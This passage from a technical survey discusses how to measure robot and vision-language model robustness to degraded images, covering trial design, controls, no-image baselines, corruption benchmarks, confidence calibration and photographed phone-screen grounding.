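With so few layouts, even the correct bootstrap is rough. If all five layouts succeed, every imaginary repeat succeeds too, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The formula for straight successes, with n set to the number of layouts, is safer then. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, raises a similar problem with long runs. Each job starts from the state the previous job left behind, so the run has to be the unit of analysis, and estimates based on few runs can be unreliable.

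The unit also depends on the claim. A claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the tester tried, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing software agents, notes that repeating one configuration many times gives a narrow interval only for that configuration. New layouts, or new rooms in a staged test, therefore usually add more information than repeats. A few repeats still help because they show how much the outcome varies when the configuration stays the same.

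These trials and controls don't measure how results vary between training runs. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 50 real trials per task, policy and condition, far more than usual, but notes that its uncertainty intervals don't include the variation from retraining the same policy. To claim that a training method improves robustness to glare, researchers therefore need to test several policies trained separately with that method.

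### Controls

**Clean runs before and after.** Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested a shirt-folding policy after someone had reorganised the laboratory. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs on four layouts, but in the retest it failed all eight runs on the same layouts. If those eight runs had been the first with a new lamp, the lamp would have appeared to cause the failures. Running a few clean reference scenes at the start and end of every session would expose such a change. If the robot does much worse on them at the end, the tester should find the cause and repeat the session.

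For each scene, a coin toss can decide whether the clean or the degraded run goes first. If all the degraded runs came last, the effects of fading daylight, warming motors and tired operators would look like effects of the degradation. The hardware trials in *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) used a similar method to compare policies, running every policy in random order on one starting layout before the operator set up the next.

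The operator in those trials didn't know which policy was running. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of learning on real robots, also gave the policies anonymous labels and reshuffled them for each layout. The operator will notice a bright lamp, but a second person can score the result from the final positions of the objects without knowing whether the lamp was on. That person needs written criteria. When three of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup down and tip it over, two called it a failure and one a success.

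The mirror study used matt panels as sham objects, to separate the effect of the reflection from that of the mirror as an obstacle. Suppose a robot completes 18 of 20 runs on an empty table, 13 of 20 with a panel and 6 of 20 with a mirror. The obstacle then accounts for about five of the lost runs and the reflection for about seven more. The split is approximate because a pale matt panel also changes the robot's view.

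The camera should keep the same position, focus, resolution and exposure mode in both conditions. If the robot normally uses automatic exposure, the tester should leave it on for the main comparison and record the values it sets. Small differences in layout also matter. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, moving the camera and the container to opposite sides changed one model's completion rate by 22 points.

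Software settings need the same care. Many policies plan a series of movements and carry out several before they use a new image. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares 50 movements per image with five for one widely used policy, and the success rate differed by 7 to 14 points, depending on the set of tasks. The same paper describes a fault in a public testing program that skips a starting layout after each success. In a degradation test, the clean and degraded runs would then use different scenes, because the robot succeeds more often in one condition than the other.

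Glare, occlusion or reflections may completely hide the evidence the robot needs. To check that the task is still possible, the tester can show the camera's images to someone who hasn't seen the clean versions and ask the question the robot has to answer, such as whether a person is standing by the door. Some images should contain no person, so that always answering yes doesn't earn a perfect score. For a robot arm, someone can operate the arm by remote control while watching only its camera feed. Arkhangelskiy recorded 396 runs with human operators on the same robot, but to compare speeds, not to test visibility.

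If people can recognize the objects in images the model gets wrong, the images contain enough information and the model failed to use it. If people fail too, the information may be missing, although software can sometimes use contrast too faint for people to notice. Scenes that people also fail on, like those with objects behind opaque dirt, belong in a safety test but need separate scores when the purpose is to compare models.

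### Floor effects and misleading averages

A model that already fails on clean scenes can't get much worse. In the mirror study, one policy completed none of its 15 runs on the Swap T task without a mirror, and none in any mirror condition. Its success rate didn't drop, but that doesn't measure its resistance to reflections.

Partial floor effects are easier to miss. Suppose glare cuts model A's success rate from 90% to 60% and model B's from 30% to 15%. B loses fewer percentage points, but it loses half its successes, while A loses a third. Reporting each model's success rates with and without glare lets readers see this. A few trial runs beforehand can also identify tasks that the model usually completes with a clean view, so that its success rate has room to drop.

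Scoring partial progress can help when a policy rarely completes the task. In another test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a policy served a pancake in only 4 of 23 runs, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. If glare stopped it from finding the spatulas, the success rate could fall by at most 17 points, while a progress score would fall much further. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Success* that such scores also reduce the number of trials needed. Their method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests that fix the number in advance.

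Averaging across conditions can hide the one that matters most. In *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, the unmodified robot succeeded in 15.5% of its runs on sunlit tiles, 35% in a corridor with a reflective floor and 42.5% beside glass. The plain average is 31%, twice the success rate on the tiles. The effect is worse when most conditions are easy. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time in five conditions and 40% in a sixth averages 88%. A report should therefore always give the success rate in the worst condition beside the average.

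### A failure rate for the warehouse robot

To calculate a failure rate in use, the tester weights the failure rate under each condition by how often that condition occurs, as in the earlier example of strong glare. The 17 setups planned for the warehouse robot can't provide a failure rate in use, because the tester chose them to expose problems, not to represent an ordinary day.

Suppose the tester then runs more trials, each with a different layout, and counts a failure whenever the robot hasn't detected a person by the time it is 3 metres away. The tester also estimates what share of the robot's encounters with people happens in each condition. The figures are invented.

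| Condition | Share of encounters | Failures in trials | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct sun or mist | 94% | 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.94% |
| Sun through the door, clean lens | 5% | 6 of 30 | 20% | 1.00% |
| Sun through the door, dusty lens | 0.8% | 15 of 30 | 50% | 0.40% |
| Mist | 0.2% | 3 of 30 | 10% | 0.02% |
| **All encounters** | **100%** | | | **2.36%** |

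The robot misses about one person in 42. Pooling the trials would give 25 failures in 190, or 13%, because more than a third of the trials took place in sun or mist, which together make up only 6% of encounters.

Most of the uncertainty in the overall failure rate comes from the ordinary condition. One failure in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%, which alone would contribute 4.4 percentage points to the overall rate. More tests in glare would barely reduce the uncertainty. The tester needs many more ordinary encounters, which are easy to collect because the robot passes people all day and someone can review the recordings.

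The shares have to be measured in encounters rather than hours. The sun may shine through the open door for only 2% of the working year, but people gather there when a lorry arrives, so more than 2% of encounters may take place in direct sun. The shares also change with the season. In a month when three times as many encounters take place in direct sun, the overall failure rate rises to about 5%.

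The warehouse can also use the table to choose a remedy. Keeping the lens clean would lower the failure rate from 2.4% to 2.1%. Closing the door whenever the sun shines through it would lower the rate to about 1.0%, provided the robot then performs as well there as in the rest of the building.

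## Corruption benchmarks applied to vision-language models

Researchers test vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images, with much the same computer-generated corruptions they use on image classifiers. But a VLM can answer correctly without using the image, and it can also explain a wrong answer convincingly.

Most VLMs first resize the picture and divide it into small squares called patches. An image encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. Resizing can remove more detail than the corruption being tested. In some of the experiments in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) shrank pictures to at most 448 pixels on the long side and used 28-pixel patches. A pedestrian 60 pixels tall in a video frame 1,920 pixels wide would shrink to 14 pixels, half the height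 of a patch, so mild blur in the original frame would hardly matter.

A model can also work out an answer from the question alone. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, researchers gave a model the questions without the images. One question asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the conclusion. The model answered that it was a flash flood or debris flow, citing exposed roots and broken logs, and the answer passed.

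Such lucky passes were rare on that benchmark, where the model scored 6.6% without images and 53.6% with them. Answers on other benchmarks are easier to guess. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), frontier models scored more than half as high without images as with them on every benchmark tested.

### Measuring what the image contributes

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) follows ImageNet-C's format, with 42 corruptions at three severity levels. It adds seven transformations that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The paper tests 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover the nine models that answer directly without reasoning first.

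The questions came from MMBench, which mostly asks about what the picture shows, and MMMU-Pro, which asks specialist questions with ten possible answers. The researchers also asked every question without its image. They call the difference between the two scores the visual gain:

VG = Acc(clean) − Acc(no image)

The relative corruption error is the share of this gain that a corruption removes:

RCE = [Acc(clean) − Acc(corrupted)] / VG × 100%

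At 100%, the model does no better with the corrupted image than with none.

| Average of nine models | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Visual gain | 46.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Loss from the mildest glass blur | 8.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Share of the visual gain lost | About 17% | About 45% |

Glass blur lowers accuracy by fewer points on MMMU-Pro but removes nearly half of what the image contributed. The drop in accuracy alone would suggest that the models are more robust to the blur on this benchmark.

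Lee and colleagues' results show how badly a score can mislead without a no-image control. They used a small trained adapter to connect an image encoder to GLM-5.3, a large language model that could not process images. The combination scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with images and 41.9% without. Moderate noise caused no clear loss. The researchers then used 180 questions to choose a severe noise level and tested it on the other 1,550, where it cut accuracy from 62.7% to 41.3%. This is about what the model scores with no image, so it doesn't show that the model could still make anything out, even though random guessing among ten answers would score only about 10%.

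Small differences from the no-image score mean little. Saxena and colleagues describe two corruptions as truly adversarial because they took one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, below its no-image score on MMMU-Pro. The model's visual gain was 7.1 points and its loss 7.4, which is a difference of one question. (The paper gives the sample as 532 questions, but the published scores are all multiples of 1/324, so only 324 seem to have counted.)

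### Which corruptions did the most damage

The table gives the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, at the low, middle and high severity levels.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL models | InternVL3.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the picture | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
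| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that enlarging and stretching disturb the patterns that the encoder has learned to expect within each patch, but they did not test this. For enlargement, cropping may be a simpler explanation. Enlarging a picture shouldn't hide anything in it, and shrinking one to 15% of its size destroys far more detail, yet shrinking lowered the four model families' scores by only 5 to 10 points. If the software cropped each enlarged picture back to its original size, a sixfold enlargement would leave only one thirty-sixth of the scene in view, and the models would have failed because the object was no longer there. Testers can rule out such errors by saving a few images exactly as they reach the encoder.

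Some of the on/off transformations can change the correct answer, so they aren't degradations in the usual sense. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1 and mirroring the picture by 6.9. But a mirror image swaps left and right, and inverted colours turn a red car cyan, so a model that correctly describes the altered picture loses marks.

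### Is a higher severity level always harder?

In benchmarks with severity levels, each level is supposed to be harder than the one below. Saxena and colleagues checked this for every combination of model and corruption. In 30% of the combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, the loss of accuracy shrank at least once as severity increased. They conclude that severity is an unreliable guide to difficulty for vision-language models.

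Chance probably accounts for many of these cases. If a corruption has no effect, its three losses fall in a random order. Only one of the six possible orders rises at every step, so 83% of these corruptions would break the rule, ignoring ties. On MMMU-Pro, half of the combinations lost no more than one point, or about three questions, even at the highest level. Saxena and colleagues argue that fixing the random seeds rules out sampling variation. Fixed seeds make the results repeatable, but a different sample of questions could still put the levels in a different order. A fairer check would include only corruptions that clearly lower scores at some level.

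Glass blur is a stronger case because, on average, it did the most harm at its lowest level on both benchmarks. The standard method swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the result. The published settings for the three levels increase only the smoothing. If the amount of swapping stayed the same, the extra smoothing may have hidden the scrambled pixels and made the picture easier to recognise. In that case, the mistaken ordering of the levels would explain the result, not any odd behaviour in the models.

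### Answers that change in both directions

Corrupting images can change many of a model's answers while lowering its accuracy only slightly. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, using BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions. They tested 13 models on 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

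| Clean image | Corrupted image | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but 16.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Other question sets will probably show fewer switches, because Sui and colleagues chose questions on which corruption had changed the answers of three small models.

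The researchers also examined the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines two quantities. C is the gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and the ideal, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. S is the entropy, scaled so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means that all the answers are equally likely. If ΔC and ΔS are the changes from the clean image to the corrupted one, then

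RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

where [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term penalises a model that becomes more certain while its confidence fits the truth less well. The last term reduces the credit for an improvement if the model becomes less certain. A negative score means that the corruption made the probabilities less reliable.

In these invented examples, A is always the right answer:

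| | Clean image | Corrupted image | ΔC | ΔS | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A 70%, others 10% each | A 40%, others 20% each | +0.30 | +0.28 | −0.30 |
| Question 2 | B 40%, A 30%, C and D 15% each | A 40%, B 30%, C and D 15% each | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Question 3 | A 60%, B 20%, C and D 10% each | B 90%, A 4%, C and D 3% each | +0.50 | −0.47 | −0.74 |

Corruption raises the number of right answers on questions 1 and 2 from one to two, yet both scores are negative. On question 1, the model is now much less confident in the right answer. Question 2 scores negative even though its answer has become right, because 40% confidence in a right answer is further from the ideal than 40% confidence in a wrong one. A machine that acts only on the top answer would still be better off. Question 3 gets the worst score because the model is now confidently wrong.

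Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while the probabilities get worse. Average accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 4.0 to 11.5 points, so this result is not typical. Across the models, average RAS correlates at 0.97 with the average change in accuracy, so it adds little to a ranking. It is more useful for finding answers that are still right but close to changing.

As corruption grew stronger, scores improved on questions that had originally been answered wrong. The researchers attribute this to instability. Guessing would produce the same pattern, because a model that can no longer recognize what is in the image may pick a different answer, which is sometimes right.

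### Stated and internal confidence

A machine could slow down or ask for help if its model's confidence fell when the view was poor. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared two measures of confidence. One is the number the model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence. The other is an internal measure, the average probability the model assigns to each piece of text in its answer. Two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, chose from four options to identify the food in each of 100 photographs, under six degradations at three levels. SmolVLM produced a usable confidence number in only one of 15 trial attempts, so the comparison covers only Qwen2-VL.

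The table reports AUROC, which measures how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | Stated confidence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
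| Strongest low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition, even in low light, where the model got only 22% right. Internal confidence was much better than stated confidence at picking out errors until the light became very poor. The difference on clean images depends on a single wrong answer, although Ferdous describes it as statistically robust. The results for blur and low resolution are better evidence, though they also come from few errors. Neither measure gave useful warning in the dimmest images, so Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches the model.

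We can learn little about real glare from this test, because Ferdous imitated it by multiplying every pixel's brightness by 1.6, 2.2 or 3. Flare adds light to dark areas and so weakens the contrast between them, but multiplication keeps that contrast. Tripling brightnesses of 20 and 40, for example, gives 60 and 120, so one area is still twice as bright as the other. Multiplication therefore does harm mainly where bright areas reach the maximum value. It also leaves out the lamp's position, the ghost images and the camera's shorter exposure.

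### Questions about driving

Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models on their driving benchmark, DriveBench, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025). They gave the models questions with clean images, with 15 types of image corruption, and with no image. The models' scores without images were comparable to their scores with clean ones. The models mentioned that an image was corrupted only when the question asked about it.

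Xie and colleagues started from a dataset in which "going straight" was the correct answer to about 79% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement, which made those questions easy to guess. They rebalanced the answers. They also favoured scenes that GPT-4o had interpreted correctly, which probably gives GPT-4o an advantage over the other models.

A newer driving test lacks the no-image condition, so its results are harder to interpret. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) imitated glare by adding a bright spot at a random place in the image. This resembles a lamp more closely than multiplying the brightness does, although the exposure still doesn't adjust to the added light. The table gives the accuracy of three of their five models.

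| Model | Street scenes, clean | Street scenes, glare | Driving theory, clean | Driving theory, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 50.4% | 50.9% |

Glare barely affected the driving-theory scores. The models may have read the images despite the glare, or answered from general knowledge of driving. DriveFusionQA-4B's scores rose slightly with glare on both sets, which suggests that it made little use of the images. Asking the same questions without images would show which explanation is right.

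In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) tested three models on street scenes with motion blur, low light or a blocked view. They conclude that moderate degradation causes severe failures, such as overlooked pedestrians and wrong judgements about whether it is safe to proceed. Their results only weakly support this, because the models already failed on clean images. CLIP, which matches pictures to phrases, missed at least one type of safety-critical object in 94% of clean scenes. Its rate of wrong safety judgements rose from 58% to 78% in the strongest low light but fell to 36% in the strongest motion blur.

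Qwen2-VL failed every safety question on clean images, mostly because the scoring counted any unclear answer as wrong and only 4% of its answers gave a clear decision. When a large block hid the middle of one scene, a GPT-family model sensibly replied that it was uncertain because it couldn't see possible hazards, and the same rule would count that answer as wrong.

### Which models these results cover

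| Study | Models tested | No-image control |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o and 11 others | Yes |
| Sui and colleagues | 13 models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 | No |
| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL-2B, SmolVLM | No |
| Cheng and Li | CLIP, SigLIP, Qwen2-VL | No |
| Saxena and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2, Gemma 3 | Yes |
| Mammen and colleagues | Five models of up to 10 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B | No |
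| Lee and colleagues | GLM-5.3 with an added image encoder | Yes |

Nobody appears to have published corruption results for the strongest models of late 2026. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of science questions, comes closest, with results for Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got 0% on the clean images of a multiple-choice chemistry set and attributes the score to the difficulty of the questions. Random guessing would normally score above 0%, so the scoring software may have failed to read the answers.

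Models that score higher on clean images don't necessarily lose less accuracy under corruption, because a model that makes more use of the image has more accuracy to lose when the image gets worse. On MMMU-Pro, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering scored 50.0% on clean images and lost up to 23.1 points under corruption. The version that answers directly scored 35.2% and lost up to 9.0 points.

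### What a VLM test should add

Every model, including commercial ones, needs its own no-image score. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) skipped the no-image run for commercial models to save money. The prompt should be worded the same with and without the image, and it should ask the model to guess if it has no image. Otherwise refusals lower the no-image score and exaggerate how much the model uses the picture.

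The test should also use several phrasings of the prompt. When Saxena and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step instead of replying with one letter, its clean score on MMMU-Pro rose from 35.2% to 42.0%, but its average loss under corruption also rose, from about 0.5 points to 3.1. A tester who used only the one-letter prompt would have judged the model far more robust. Other text in the prompt also affects accuracy under corruption. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), blur combined with misleading retrieved documents lowered all four models' accuracy by more than the sum of the losses each caused alone.

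A model also needs credit for declining to answer when the picture doesn't show enough. In earlier work that Ferdous summarises, models that declined under severe corruption had better-calibrated confidence than models that guessed. One simple rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when

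p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 3, the threshold is 75%. Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, while model B declines 30 and gets 66 of the other 70 right. A scores 80 − 60 = 20 and B scores 66 − 12 = 54, although A got more questions right. The value of k should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

This rule doesn't show whether the model declined for a good reason. To find out, the tester can ask people which degraded images still contain the answer. The report should then give the share of unanswerable images on which the model declined, and the same share for answerable images.

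Finally, the tester should count the answers that turn wrong separately from those that turn right, and compare both counts with those from a harmless change, such as shifting the clean picture by one pixel. Suppose that in 500 questions glare turns 40 answers wrong and 25 right, while the shift turns 22 wrong and 21 right. Accuracy falls by only 3 points in glare, but glare turns 18 more answers wrong than the shift does. The 43 answers that change after the shift also show that the model's answers are unstable even without glare.

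## Vision-language models on images degraded by physical conditions

Corrupting stored images is easy, but it doesn't show how a VLM would do on photographs taken in bad conditions. In *GlassGround*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for the task of locating a named button on a phone screen. An assistant in smart glasses needs this ability to guide someone through an app if its only view of the phone comes from the glasses' camera.

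The researchers collected 536 screenshots from 102 iPhone and Android apps and wrote 3,250 tasks, each describing one thing to tap. They displayed each screenshot on the phone it came from, and someone wearing a camera held the phone and photographed it. The cameras were two generations of Meta's Aria research glasses and two headsets, Meta's Quest 3 and Samsung's Galaxy XR. Using four cameras under four lighting conditions gave 16 photographs of each screenshot.

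The model receives an image and an instruction and answers with a point, which is correct if it falls inside the target's outline. The researchers drew the outlines on the screenshots and used the corners of the phone screen to map them onto the photographs. A second check revised the outlines in 40% of cases, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.16 points.

Other testers could also show a saved screenshot instead of a live app, which kept the content identical in all 16 photographs. They could also write the tasks from the screenshots alone, as the researchers did, so that they can't leave out targets that are hard to see in the photographs. However, the researchers picked frames from the Aria glasses' video where the screen was clear. An assistant in everyday use would receive blurrier frames.

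### Accuracy on screenshots and photographs

| Model | Screenshots | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten open models | 94.8% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B (open) | 96.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.8% | 58.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 83.6% | 16.5% |

The last three models ran on a sample of 500 tasks. The open models averaged 95.4% and 48.5% on the same sample, so the comparison is fair. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna for their efficiency, and neither is its company's strongest model.

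The ranking of the ten open models changed considerably between screenshots and photographs. Qwen3.8-27B was last on screenshots and first on photographs, while Muse Glimmer-30B fell from second place to tenth. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.03, so screenshot accuracy did not help in choosing a model for photographs. Those two models account for most of the change, since the correlation among the other eight is 0.76. The screenshot scores were also close, with only 4.3 points between the best and worst.

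### How well computed images replace photographs

To find out what lowered the accuracy, Wang and colleagues made two versions of each photograph by computer. For the first, they shrank the screenshot until the target was the same size as in the photograph, then put the screenshot on a grey background. For the second, they tilted the screenshot to match the phone and pasted it over the phone's screen in the photograph. This version has real surroundings, but its screen content was not photographed.

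| Image | Average of ten open models | Points lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 94.8% | – |
| Shrunk screenshot | 85.4% | 9.4 |
| Tilted and pasted into the photograph | 77.7% | 7.7 |
| Photograph | 48.5% | 29.2 |

Nearly two thirds of the loss came at the last step, when real camera pixels replaced the digital ones. That step accounted for an even larger share of Claude Sonnet 5.5's loss, 24.7 of 26.9 points. The model had still scored 95.0% on the pasted screenshots.

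The result of such a breakdown can depend on the order of the steps, because blur may do more harm to a screen that is already small. The researchers therefore also straightened the photographs, so that the phone's screen faced forwards and filled the image. This gives four combinations:

| | Digital pixels | Camera pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Screen fills the image | 94.8% | 63.1% |
| Screen small and tilted | 77.7% | 48.5% |

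Camera pixels lowered the score by 31.7 points in the first row and 29.2 in the second. The small, tilted view lowered it by 17.1 points with digital pixels and 14.7 with camera pixels, so the order of the steps makes little difference here.

The pasted screenshots match the real ones almost exactly in size, angle and background, but the models fail on them much less often. The open models missed 22% of the targets in the pasted versions and 52% in the photographs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 missed 5% and 30% respectively. Estimates based on the pasted images would therefore understate the failure rate by a factor of more than two for the open models and six for Claude.

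The ten open models ranked in nearly the same order on the pasted images as on the photographs (rank correlation 0.93), because they all lost between 27.5 and 31.4 points at the last step. A computed test can thus pick the right model and still greatly overestimate how well it performs on photographs.

### What the last step leaves unexplained

The loss in performance from pasted screenshots to photographs has many causes, including lens blur, poor focus, hand movement, noise, exposure, image processing, reflections, and dark bands caused by the screen's flicker. Occlusion may also account for part of the loss, because a pasted screenshot would cover any finger in front of the phone. Wang and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work.

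The last step lowered scores by about 35 points for targets 20 pixels across, but by only 8 for targets 200 pixels across. This suggests that losing fine detail matters a lot, although blur, noise and compression can all remove such detail.

A tester could separate some of the causes by adding them to the pasted screenshots one at a time. The tester could photograph a sharp test chart displayed on the phone to measure how much the camera blurs the screen, then use software to apply the same blur to the pasted screenshots. If accuracy fell most of the way to 48.5%, blur would be the main cause. A photograph of the phone with its screen off would record only the reflections, which the tester could also add to the screenshots, using pixel values proportional to light intensity.

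### Direct sun and the choice of camera

The table gives the average accuracy of the ten open models in each setting.

| Camera | Lights off | Indoor lighting | Outdoor shade | Direct sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria, first generation | 20.1% | 20.7% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Aria, second generation | 54.9% | 65.9% | 39.4% | 17.7% |
| Galaxy XR | 64.0% | 79.4% | 74.9% | 38.4% |
| Quest 3 | 79.1% | 82.5% | 77.4% | 47.0% |

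Direct sun was the hardest condition for every camera. Average accuracy across the four cameras was 62% under indoor lighting and 27% in the sun, although the researchers had set the phones to full brightness outdoors.

Some of the harm from sunlight may be specific to screens. The photographs taken in the sun show reflections and horizontal dark bands across the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bands arise when the camera's exposure is out of step with the phone's refresh or dimming cycle. A printed sign or a cardboard box wouldn't produce them, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a model would recognise ordinary objects in the sun. The study also gives no lux values for its named lighting conditions.

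The camera affected accuracy as much as the lighting did. Under indoor lighting, accuracy ranged from 21% with the older Aria glasses to 83% with the Quest 3. The overall average of 48.5% weights all 16 settings equally, and leaving out the older glasses would raise it to 60%.

The researchers calculated a 95% interval of 28.7 to 29.8 points for the loss at the last step. They resampled whole screenshots, which correctly keeps all the tasks and photographs of one screen together. The interval is narrow because there were 536 screenshots, but it applies only to these four cameras, and the loss with a fifth could easily fall outside it.

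Poor photographs don't fully explain the low scores. In indoor images from the older Aria glasses, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 59% of the targets with the lights off and 66% with them on, while the open models averaged about 20% both ways. The images therefore contained enough information to do many of the tasks the open models failed. Asking people to find the remaining targets would help show how many were visible.

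### Zooming, straightening and training on pairs

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies, the simplest of which was zooming in. The model makes a first guess, software enlarges the area around it to twice its size, and the model answers again. This raised the open models' average from 48.5% to 59.4% on photographs and from 77.7% to 89.8% on pasted screenshots, so the gap between the two stayed at about 30 points. Zooming helps with small targets but can't restore detail that the camera didn't record. It also fails if the first guess is too far off for the enlarged area to include the target.

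Straightening the screen automatically worked slightly better, with an average of 63.0%. Muse Glimmer-30B rose from 39.8% to 69.2%, moving from last place to first among the open models. Its main difficulty was apparently the small, tilted view. But straightening made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and cut GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 58.4% to 46.7%. A tester should therefore try such a step on the exact model that will use it.

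The third remedy was further training on 4,636 pairs of screenshots and photographs. The researchers made two copies of a model. One stayed fixed and processed the screenshot, while the other learned to find the same target in the photograph. The training loss was

L = L_coord + 1 − cos(z_p, z_c)

where L_coord penalises wrong coordinates, and z_p and z_c are the lists of numbers by which the two copies represent the target in the photograph and in the screenshot. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the last two terms push the model to represent a blurred button as it would a sharp one.

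| Model | Before training | Trained on coordinates only | Full method | Full method and zooming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 55.1% | 61.8% | 64.5% | 69.6% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 45.8% | 54.3% | 58.0% | 64.4% |

Most of the gain came from ordinary training on photographs, and matching the representations added about 3 points. Accuracy on screenshots changed by less than a point. The training data came from only two of the cameras and from Android phones, but both models also improved with the other two cameras and on iPhone screens. Unlike zooming, the training narrowed the gap between pasted screenshots and photographs from about 29 points to 23 or 24.

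Training a third copy of each model on the same screenshots, pasted into photographs and blurred by software, would show whether the training needed real photographs. If this copy did as well as the one trained on real photographs, developers could skip the photography.

### Why photographed documents cause less trouble

Photographing a page sometimes lowers accuracy less than this. Cui and colleagues tested six general VLMs on their scanned and photographed document pages. Five scored between 86 and 90 in every condition, including flashlight glare, shadows and pages seen through a transparent material. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, scored 89.4 on scans and 89.3 in difficult light.

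Several differences could explain the contrast with phone screens. A printed page doesn't flicker, and it usually fills more of the picture than a phone held in front of a headset. The researchers also retook unreadable photographs. Context may help too, because a model can work out a smudged word from the rest of the sentence, while a small grey icon has little around it to identify it. The benchmark doesn't include the models' scores on the original files, so it is unknown how much photographing the pages lowered them.

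*CC-OCR V2* (2026), another document benchmark, reports similar findings. Model scores were fairly stable across photographs, scans and screenshots, but most models did worse on blurred or low-resolution images, and shadows also affected the results. The amount of detail left in the image seems to matter more than whether a camera took it.

In *DocPTBench*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the shape of the page was the main problem. On English pages, the document model PaddleOCR-VL got 10.5% of its output wrong on the originals, 37.5% on "photographed" pages and 15.9% after commercial software had flattened them. Flattening thus removed 80% of the added error, whereas straightening the phone screens recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. But Du and colleagues photographed only 400 of the 1,381 pages and simulated the rest. If the simulation bends pages realistically but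 adds too little blur and noise, flattening will look more effective than it is.

### Rendered and edited images in "physical" benchmarks

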